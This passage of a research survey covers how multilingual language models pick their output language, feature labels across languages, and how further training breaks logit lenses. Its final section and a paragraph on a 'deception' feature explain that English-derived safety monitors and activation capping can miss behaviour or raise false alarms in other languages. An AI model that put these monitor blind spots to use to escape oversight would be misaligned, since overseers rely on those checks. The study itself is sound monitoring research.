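If concept and language are separate, each may become usable at a different layer. Qian and Scherrer looked for these layers in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer base model, using sentences that it translates well for one language pair and badly for another. For example, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but fail on the same sentence from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the activation at the prompt's last token, the colon after the target language's name, from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

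Qian and Scherrer compared four donors to test whether an improvement comes from the sentence's content or from something common to every good run, such as an instruction to write English.

| Donor | What goes into the bad run |
|---|---|
| Matched | The activation from the good run on the same sentence |
| Shuffled | The activation from a good run on a different sentence |
| Mean | The average over all good runs, rescaled to a normal length |
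| Mean difference | The original activation plus the average difference between good and bad runs |

Only the matched donor contains the content of the sentence in question. If all four work equally well, the effect can't depend on that content. The mean difference also tests whether adding the same direction to every sentence is enough.

For the six pairs of directions in which the good run translated into English, all four donors took effect together. The table shows how much they raised the output's chrF++ score, which measures similarity to the correct English translation on a scale from 0 to 100 by counting matching words and strings of characters.

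| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Between 68 and 94 per cent of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair. An activation from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, because it supplied only the language.

Content appeared one layer later. When both translation directions had the same output language, the patch could affect only the quality of the translation. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4.

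A reading-comprehension test shows the same step much more clearly. Gemma read a passage and chose one of four answers. Qian and Scherrer kept the 943 cases in which it answered a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and again patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. With the matched donor, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. The shuffled and mean donors stayed at 0.26 and 0.24, about what random guessing gives. Accuracy without a patch was 0.10 because the questions were chosen for the model's wrong answers, so the rise to 0.22 doesn't necessarily mean that the patch carried any information about the answer. The answers are single letters, so this test confirms the layer at which content arrives but can't show whether the model defaults to English.

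For other target languages, such as Chinese or Russian, most switches came later, at layers 22 to 24, and were less common. At best, 44 per cent of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12 per cent from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. The estimate of layer 24 for the last two pairs therefore rests on few cases, though the logit lens gives it some support. On prompts that asked for Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10 per cent of the probability up to layer 23, then 38 per cent at layer 24 and 97 per cent at the end.

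The donor prompts all ended in "English:", so the first result alone shows only when a request for English takes effect, not whether the early signal is a default. The evidence for a default is the contrast with languages that took effect later, together with another logit-lens reading. While Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability on common English words such as articles and prepositions rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent. The lens's usual bias towards English and the English source text may each account for some of that. Qian and Scherrer describe a default towards English and other well-represented languages in Latin script. Italian, which took effect early in the Llama 2 experiment, would fit that description.

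The order of the three steps was the same in two other models.

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two steps are harder to tell apart in Llama, because the change to English was gradual, from layer 10 to 13, and the right sentence already had a slight advantage at layer 13. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the concept entered before the language.

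Information at the last token can change the output at these layers, but the model may compute that information at other layers. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's output language through features in the first few layers, but patching Gemma before layer 15 had almost no effect. One possible reason is that after an early patch at a single layer, attention can bring the original language back from earlier tokens, whereas the swaps in Claude held the features at their new values up to a chosen layer.

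### An effective signal that sparse features miss

Adding a single direction could switch Gemma to English, but a small set of SAE features accounted for only part of that direction. Qian and Scherrer took the direction from the average bad run to the average good run and measured how much of its squared length the 50 most relevant features could reproduce. The share was 80 per cent at layer 13, fell to 48 and 54 per cent at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens, and rose to 76 per cent at layer 17. Doubling the number of features at layer 15 raised the share only to 54 per cent.

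They also tried to switch the output language using the features themselves. They picked three to seven features per layer, after checking by hand that the text activating them was in the right languages, then removed the features of the old language, added those of the new one, or did both. At most 5 per cent of outputs were in English, the same as without any change. Using more features, a smaller dictionary or four times the strength made no difference. In the same layers, the matched, mean and mean-difference donors produced English in 76 to 97 per cent of outputs.

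The SAEs reconstructed these activations well, so a poor overall fit doesn't explain the failure. They also captured content. When Qian and Scherrer removed the features specific to one sentence from the matched donor, the result improved by 4.6 points at layer 16 but worsened by 3.6 at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. Someone looking at layer 16 for what makes the output English would thus find features that respond to English, but changing them would not change the output language.

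The later distinction between closely related languages shows the reverse. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features could reproduce 91 to 95 per cent of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing them didn't change the output language. Even copying the entire activation switched only 6 to 7 per cent of outputs, compared with 0 to 3 per cent without a patch. So the features aren't the problem, and the last token of the prompt may be the wrong place to intervene. Qian and Scherrer also patched only the first step of the generation, which may not be enough if the model selects the language again with each word.

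The feature results are reliable only for Gemma. In Qwen, the features also failed to switch the output to English, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than in Gemma. In Llama, the reconstruction was too poor for the test.

### Choosing a script

Script is a simpler case, because a model can change it while keeping the language. *The Latin Substrate* studied Hindi and Arabic in four open models and found that each language's two scripts become easier to tell apart in the later layers. Adding the average difference between the two scripts' activations at every layer made the model answer in the other script, mostly with the meaning intact.

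Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues built one such direction from Hindi and Arabic. It also switched output to Latin script from Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts that hadn't been used to build it. When reversed, it led to different scripts for different languages, with Polish sometimes drifting into Cyrillic and Indonesian into Thai letters. The direction seems to separate Latin from other scripts, while something else determines which non-Latin script the model uses.

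The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). In Llama-3.1-8B, they turned romanised Hindi into Devanagari by replacing the outputs of five heads, most of them in late layers, with those from a run in Devanagari. This changed the script of 36 per cent of the answers when done for the first generated token only, and of all the answers when done for every token. Replacing the outputs of only the top three heads had no effect. Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian and Greek.

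A patch at one step can miss this kind of choice. That makes the explanation suggested for Nynorsk and Swedish more plausible, though nobody has run the repeated patch on those languages.

The mechanism for Latin script was more diffuse, with no small group of heads standing out. Patching the same five heads at every token worked in 77 per cent of cases. Turning off the ten strongest heads made 20 per cent of Devanagari answers come out in Latin letters, but no Latin answers came out in Devanagari. Latin therefore seems to be the fallback when the mechanism for another script fails, much as English seems to be the fallback language.

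How much a change of script alters the features depends on which features are counted and how familiar the script is. Karne found an overlap of 0.73 between Serbian's two scripts. By contrast, Karne reports that *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that romanising a language activates a largely different set of language-associated features. That study did not count content features, and romanised text is often rare in training data, whereas people do read and write Serbian in both scripts.

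### Borrowing features from a stronger language

If languages share features for reasoning, a model may do worse in Korean than in English because those features are less active. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tested this on mathematics problems. They took problems that a model solved in English but not in, say, Korean, and looked for features that were the most active one at some token of a correct English solution and never in the failed Korean ones. They dropped the commonest half of these and the rarest tenth. During Korean generation, they then added the directions of the remaining features at layer 20, in proportion to how much more active each one was in English:

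$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_f \big(\bar f^{\,\text{English}} - \bar f^{\,\text{Korean}}\big)\, d_f$$

Of the 28 features chosen for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages. The other three responded to the English words "of", "the" and "to". Many of the shared features were weaker in Korean. For example, one that responded to 필요 ("need") had a peak activation of 28 in Korean and 64 in English.

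The next table gives the percentage of problems that Gemma-2-9B solved on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last two rows give its English scores when the researchers suppressed either the features they had chosen for each target language or random features. Its normal English score was 56.9%.

| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Chosen features added | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
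| Random features added | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| English, chosen features suppressed | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| English, random features suppressed | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

The evidence is strongest for Korean, where the chosen features helped, random ones hurt, and suppressing the chosen ones lowered the English score by almost seven points. For Vietnamese, random features helped slightly more than the chosen ones. On the 311-problem test, the gains were three more problems solved in Thai, ten in Korean and eleven in Vietnamese. Song and colleagues also selected the features using right and wrong answers on the same benchmarks.

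Across two models, three benchmarks and two source languages (English and Spanish), the method closed between 1 and 69 per cent of the gap to the stronger language. The outputs mostly stayed in the target language. Some gains came from English features, which is further evidence that the effects of these features can carry over to other languages. The size of the benefit is unpredictable.

### What an English label predicts in another language

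A feature that is weaker in Korean may fall below its threshold in a language with less training data, and its label would not show this. Karne tested this with published labels for Gemma-3-27B. The selected features were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and had labels about content, such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions". The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

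| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Averaged over the two scripts, features at layer 53 failed to activate on Serbian text 30.1 per cent of the time, about four times as often as on reworded English. The comparison overstates the gap, because Karne chose the features for being active on English and Russian. This selection can't explain the difference in failure rate between the two Serbian scripts, because their wording is identical and neither was used to choose the features. Cyrillic is probably the rarer of the two scripts in the training data.

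Labels from two different language models gave the same result, and so did the full set of features before Karne removed those with labels about form. Better wording of the labels alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the features themselves respond less reliably. A feature's failure to respond doesn't prove that the concept is absent, since a more general feature may have responded instead.

A feature's English label is therefore a reasonable first guess at its meaning in another language. Even in the worst case here, the features activated on about two thirds of the sentences. But a feature's failure to activate is poor evidence that the concept is absent. If a feature labelled "deception" does not activate on a Serbian text, the text may still be deceptive, so anyone who uses the feature for monitoring needs to measure how often it misses deception in Serbian.

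The feature's list of promoted tokens is the same whatever the prompt's language, but it doesn't show whether the feature will be active, or which word will be most likely once the language features have added their effects. A feature with "large" and "big" at the top of its list may well help to produce 大 on a Chinese prompt, as the swaps in Claude suggest.

Checking a feature in a new language requires measuring how often it is active on translations of the sentences that activate it in English, and seeing what the model writes in that language when the feature is amplified. Karne made the first measurement for hundreds of sentences but didn't change the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues did, but with groups of features and in three languages that all have plenty of training data.

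## When further training changes the language a model works in

Developers who adapt a model to Japanese or Basque change its weights, and then usually run it on Japanese or Basque text. A lens fitted on the base model in English can therefore fail because the weights changed, because the language changed, or both. Running the same text through the base model helps to separate these causes. If the lens already fails there, the change of language is enough to explain the failure, but if it fails only in the adapted model, the further training caused it.

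### Where adaptation changes a model

Learning a new language could change how a model's middle layers represent concepts, which would make old probes and features out of date. Or it could change only the late layers, so that the same middle-layer activation now leads to a Japanese word. The rows of the unembedding matrix W_U may change as well, and some developers also modify the vocabulary.

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued pretraining Gemma 3 4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. To find out which layers matter, they then reset six neighbouring layers at a time to their base weights. The table shows the resulting changes in reading comprehension accuracy, in percentage points, and in translation score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

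| Layers restored | Comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24 to 29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28 to 33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

The training had lowered comprehension in all five language families, and restoring the middle layers recovered part of the loss. Restoring the late layers hardly affected comprehension but badly damaged translation. This fits Qian and Scherrer's patching results on the same base model, where content took effect at layer 17 and the specific non-English target language at layer 24.

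But an old layer may also fail because it no longer matches the new layers around it. When Ahuja and Blevins restored the base model's last six layers, translation into English got worse in four of the five families, although the base model's late layers could write English well. So the losses don't measure only what the replaced layers had learned about the new languages.

Freezing layers during training avoids this mismatch. With layers 10 to 15 frozen, models each trained on one language family learned their languages almost as well as models trained without restrictions. Average perplexity fell from 10.19 to 7.56 with the layers frozen, compared with 7.30 without restrictions. The models with frozen layers also did slightly better than the base model on comprehension. A model can therefore learn a language without changing the weights in those layers, though the activations there can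 still change because training alters the layers below.

Some developers deliberately train only the outer layers when adding a language. *ELO* (2026) trains only the first and last layers on the new language. *Enemray* (2026), a model for Hassaniya Arabic, updates the first ten and last two of its 42 layers during continued pretraining. At layer 20 of such a model, updates to the first ten layers can change the activation h, and only updates to the last two can change how later layers process it. But Enemray's supervised fine-tuning then adapts every layer, so a lens for the base model would need to be checked again after that stage.

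The choice of training text also affects how far the weights move. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B on Basque, either alone or with 20 per cent English, and kept the vocabulary unchanged. The weights had moved seven times farther without English than with it after 100 steps, and fifteen times farther after 1,000. Both versions eventually predicted Basque about equally well. On tasks where the model had to infer a rule from examples in the prompt, such as picking the largest of three numbers, accuracy fell from 45 to 20 per cent without English and only to 43 per cent with it. A base lens seems riskier to use on the version trained on Basque alone, although distance between weights doesn't measure how much a readout changes. Measuring perplexity on Basque would not reveal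 this risk, because the two versions score about the same.

### When the vocabulary changes

A token readout ranks row numbers, and a vocabulary file turns each number into text. If the numbers come to stand for different tokens, the readout becomes nonsense even when the activations are unchanged.

Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe how Liquid AI nearly doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 65,000 tokens to 128,000. Of the 64,400 old tokens in use, 63,151 kept their spelling, but every one of them got a new number. Someone who used the new output head with the old vocabulary file would see the wrong word almost everywhere. Matching tokens by spelling fixes this for the old tokens, but the 61,866 new ones have no row in the old head, so they can't appear in a readout that uses it.

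The new head doesn't solve the problem immediately either. Each new token's row starts as the average of the rows for the N old tokens that used to spell it. If x is the vector that the head reads, after normalisation, the new token's score is

$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} w_s \cdot x$$

A new token whose row is the average of its old pieces' rows can't score higher than the highest-scoring piece. If a word's three old pieces score 6, 1 and 2, the new token for the whole word scores 3 and ranks below the first piece. Until training changes the new rows, a lens will tend to show pieces of a word even when the whole word now has its own token.

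Smith and colleagues first trained only the new rows, which recovered 4.8 of the 5.8 benchmark points lost in the tokeniser swap. At this stage, a lens fitted on the old model should still give the same scores for the old tokens if both tokenisers split the text in the same way. Matching splits are plausible for much English text but unlikely for Hindi, which now takes 2.4 times fewer tokens. They then trained all the weights on another 400 billion tokens, and there is no guarantee that the old lens still works after that.

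Splitting text into different tokens also changes a model's activations. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) points out that new tokens in the context change the inputs to attention, and therefore the representations used to predict the next token. Retraining adds to this change. According to earlier work cited in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), replacing a tokeniser takes extensive continued pretraining, and larger vocabulary extensions need longer training. A model with a very different vocabulary has therefore usually had a lot of further training.

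A change to a single row of the matrix is harder to notice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports making one faulty token unreachable and later giving its slot to a marker that separates files. The matrix kept its size, so old software would run without an error and print the old token's text whenever the marker ranked high.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) builds new output rows from a model's activations. It finds the earliest layer at which the model has assembled a split word from its pieces, fits a rotation from that layer's activations to the existing rows, and applies the rotation to the word's activation. This relies on the same alignment between activations and output rows as a lens does. The new rows then go through further training, so the fitted rotation may not describe the final model.

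### Two generations of Japanese models

The first version of Swallow, a Japanese model built from Llama 2, has a larger vocabulary than Llama 2, which can complicate comparisons between them. Its developers continued pretraining Llama 2 on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 13-billion-parameter versions of both models. When the answer was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers favoured English words, while Swallow's gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese words. Swallow's middle layers generally did this even when the answer was French or Chinese.

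Swallow was built from Llama 2, so training of some kind must have caused the difference. But its vocabulary had also grown from 32,000 tokens to 43,176, and Zhong and colleagues' score is higher for words with fewer tokens. Some of the increase in Japanese could therefore come from Japanese words being split into fewer tokens. Zhong and colleagues' third model, LLM-jp, was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start, so it can't show what happens when an English-centred model learns Japanese.

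In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) started from a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Swallow. Other developers had built it from Qwen-3-8B by continuing its pretraining on Japanese and training it further to follow instructions and reason in English. Jinnai then used supervised fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning to make it reason in Japanese. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, wrote its reasoning in Japanese on every problem tested, even when the problem was in English. Swallow reasoned in Japanese on at most a quarter of the problems in any English benchmark.

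Jinnai applied the logit lens to all three models at the first token of the reasoning and scored each layer on how strongly it preferred non-English tokens. A score close to 1 means the layer prefers only non-English tokens. Qwen-3 turned to English at an earlier layer than the other two. The next table gives CAT-Thinking's score minus Swallow's.

| Problems | Middle layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
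| Science, in English | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| Science, in Japanese | −0.05 | +0.57 |
| Competition mathematics | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Programming | +0.03 | +0.55 |

The two models are similar until the last few layers, where Swallow switches to English and CAT-Thinking doesn't. This suggests that the last round of training mostly changed which language the model outputs.

The score can't tell Japanese tokens from Chinese ones, so it would stay the same if training replaced Chinese tokens with Japanese ones in the middle layers. In the example Jinnai inspected by hand, CAT-Thinking's top tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers onward, while Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese ones. Counting only tokens written in kana, the syllabic characters that Chinese doesn't use, would detect some such replacements but miss Japanese words written in characters the two languages share.

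The choice of position could also have distorted the result. CAT-Thinking begins its reasoning with a stock question about whether it may solve this kind of problem 85 per cent of the time, so the lens may be picking up the start of that phrase. The phrase can't explain the whole difference, since it appeared in only 31 per cent of the programming answers, where the difference was among the largest. Reading later positions would better test the language of the reasoning as a whole.

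The Japanese pretraining seems to have affected the model even where the output didn't show it. Jinnai took Qwen-3 without the Swallow training and gave it the same initial supervised training and first stage of reinforcement learning. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese, whereas the Swallow-based model reached 100 per cent within a few hundred steps. Swallow's additional training on instructions and reasoning may have contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Japanese text.

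### Training only the last layers

If the choice of language happens late, training only the last layers should be enough to change it. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LINGUAMAP* on Qwen-3-32B, which often answers in English when it should use another language. They decoded each layer with the logit lens and identified the language of the resulting words. English dominated until layer 55 of 64. After that, the target language became more probable, and the activations for translated prompts began to diverge.

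They then trained the last two layers (they recommend three in the appendix) on questions about business subjects, with reasoning and answers in the language of the question. For comparison, they also trained the whole model and, separately, randomly chosen layers. Each cell shows the percentage of answers in the right language, followed by the task score.

| Test | Before | Whole model | Last layers | Random layers |
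|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, instructions in English | 8 / 61 | 100 / 79 | 100 / 74 | 98 / 2 |
| Mathematics, all in one language | 66 / 67 | 99 / 91 | 99 / 87 | 66 / 0 |
| Reading, with wrong answers in English | 42 / 16 | 76 / 18 | 98 / 18 | 38 / 0 |

Training about 5 per cent of the weights did nearly as well as training all of them, and better on the test with misleading English answers. BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, also answered in the right language about 98 to 100 per cent of the time after training of only its last layer, but it solved at most 4 per cent of the mathematics problems.

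The random layers are a poor control because training them broke the model. On the exam questions, the resulting model used the right language 98 per cent of the time but gave almost no correct answers. Training two middle layers without breaking the model would be a fairer comparison. The results show that changing the last layers is enough to correct the language, but not that the base model's output language is normally determined there. Qian and Scherrer's patching provides separate evidence that it is determined in the late layers.

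Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers looked almost the same after training, and take this as evidence that the change stayed local. But those layers were frozen, and information in a transformer doesn't flow from later layers to earlier ones, so their activations have to be identical for identical text. Any small differences must come from different text.

If the base model's lens at layer 30 were reused after this training, it would give exactly the same readout as before, even though the model's answer had changed from English to Hindi. The readout would still describe what the activation meant in the base model, but not what the fine-tuned model does with it.

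### Comparing models that don't share a base

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, with Llama 3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. When translating from English into Chinese, Aya gave some probability to several languages, including Japanese, in layers 20 to 27, although English still had the highest probability. Llama showed almost only English until its final layers, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed mostly Chinese throughout.

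Across 54 translation tasks, Aya's language probabilities differed significantly from Llama's in eight of 13 languages. In all three models, the output language affected the readouts more than the input language did. The Japanese signal in Aya is less certain because Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some Japanese and Chinese tokens probably still overlapped.

These results fit the idea that balanced training reduces the role of English, but they can't establish it because the three models differ in their pretraining text, vocabulary and later training. The study didn't compare Chinese-LLaMA-2 with Llama 2, its natural baseline, and even then anyone making that comparison would have to account for the 20,000 tokens added to the vocabulary.

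| Comparison | Same model before and after? | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Blevins | Yes | Old layers that don't match the new ones |
| Elhady and colleagues, with and without English | Yes | Less Basque text in the mixed version |
| Zhong and colleagues, Llama 2 and Swallow | Yes | The larger vocabulary |
| Zhong and colleagues, LLM-jp | No | Almost everything about the models |
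| Jinnai | Yes | Training in instructions and reasoning |
| Tamo and colleagues | Yes | Practice with the format of the questions |
| Trinley and colleagues | No | Pretraining text, vocabulary and later training |

All the lens studies in the table used the logit lens, which tends to overstate the role of English even before further training. Comparing a trained model with its base cancels this bias only if training doesn't change the bias. None of the three lens studies that compared a model with its own base reports applying the old and new output heads to the same activations, which would show how much of the shift came from the head.

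### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Safety monitors often rely on directions that researchers found using English prompts. One such direction, the Assistant Axis, points from a model's activations when it plays a character towards its activations when it answers as an ordinary assistant. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed this axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using translations of the same 30 roles and 50 questions.

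The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with an average of 0.74. The axes from two English runs had a similarity of 0.97, and those from two Swahili runs had 0.89. Random error alone would give an expected similarity between English and Swahili of about √(0.97 × 0.89), or 0.93, so it can't explain the Swahili result. A monitor that uses the English axis would detect only 38 per cent of a movement along the Swahili axis.

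Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.62 despite its large share of the web. Languages whose words were split into more pieces tended to have axes less similar to the English one, but this didn't fully account for the pattern. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and another language model judged which responses counted as role-playing, so some of the differences could come from the prompts or the judge.

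When Yoo and colleagues decoded the axes with the Jacobian lens, the first token direction selected was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. Two axes can therefore get the same label and still point in quite different directions, so a list of tokens would have hidden most of the differences between languages. The logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language.

The English limit transferred to other languages less well than the English direction did. Activation capping pushes an activation back towards the assistant end of the axis whenever it falls below a fixed limit. With the limit chosen for English, the average activation for ordinary answers was above the limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Suppose ordinary English answers score 10, English role-play scores 4, and the limit is 7. If ordinary Swahili answers score 6 and Swahili role-play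 scores 3, capping would act on both. Lowering the limit to 4.5 would fix this example, but changing the limit cannot recover information that lies outside the English direction.

Steering depended much less on the language of the axis. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages with prompts that asked the model to play an amoral character and then to help with something harmful. Without steering, the model gave useful help with the harmful request in 51 per cent of cases. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced this to 23 per cent. When they steered away from the assistant, each language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help on average than the English axis. The English direction therefore kept most of its effect on average, although the difference could be larger in a language such as Swahili.

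This study compares languages within one model and has no version from before post-training, so it can't show whether pretraining or later training made the axes differ between languages. Anyone who reuses an English monitor on a model adapted to Swahili has to deal with both the change of language and the further training, which can make a probe unreliable even in English. Ordinary Swahili conversations are enough to reveal a threshold that raises constant false alarms. Checking whether the monitor misses real cases also requires Swahili examples of the behaviour it is supposed to detect, run through the adapted model.
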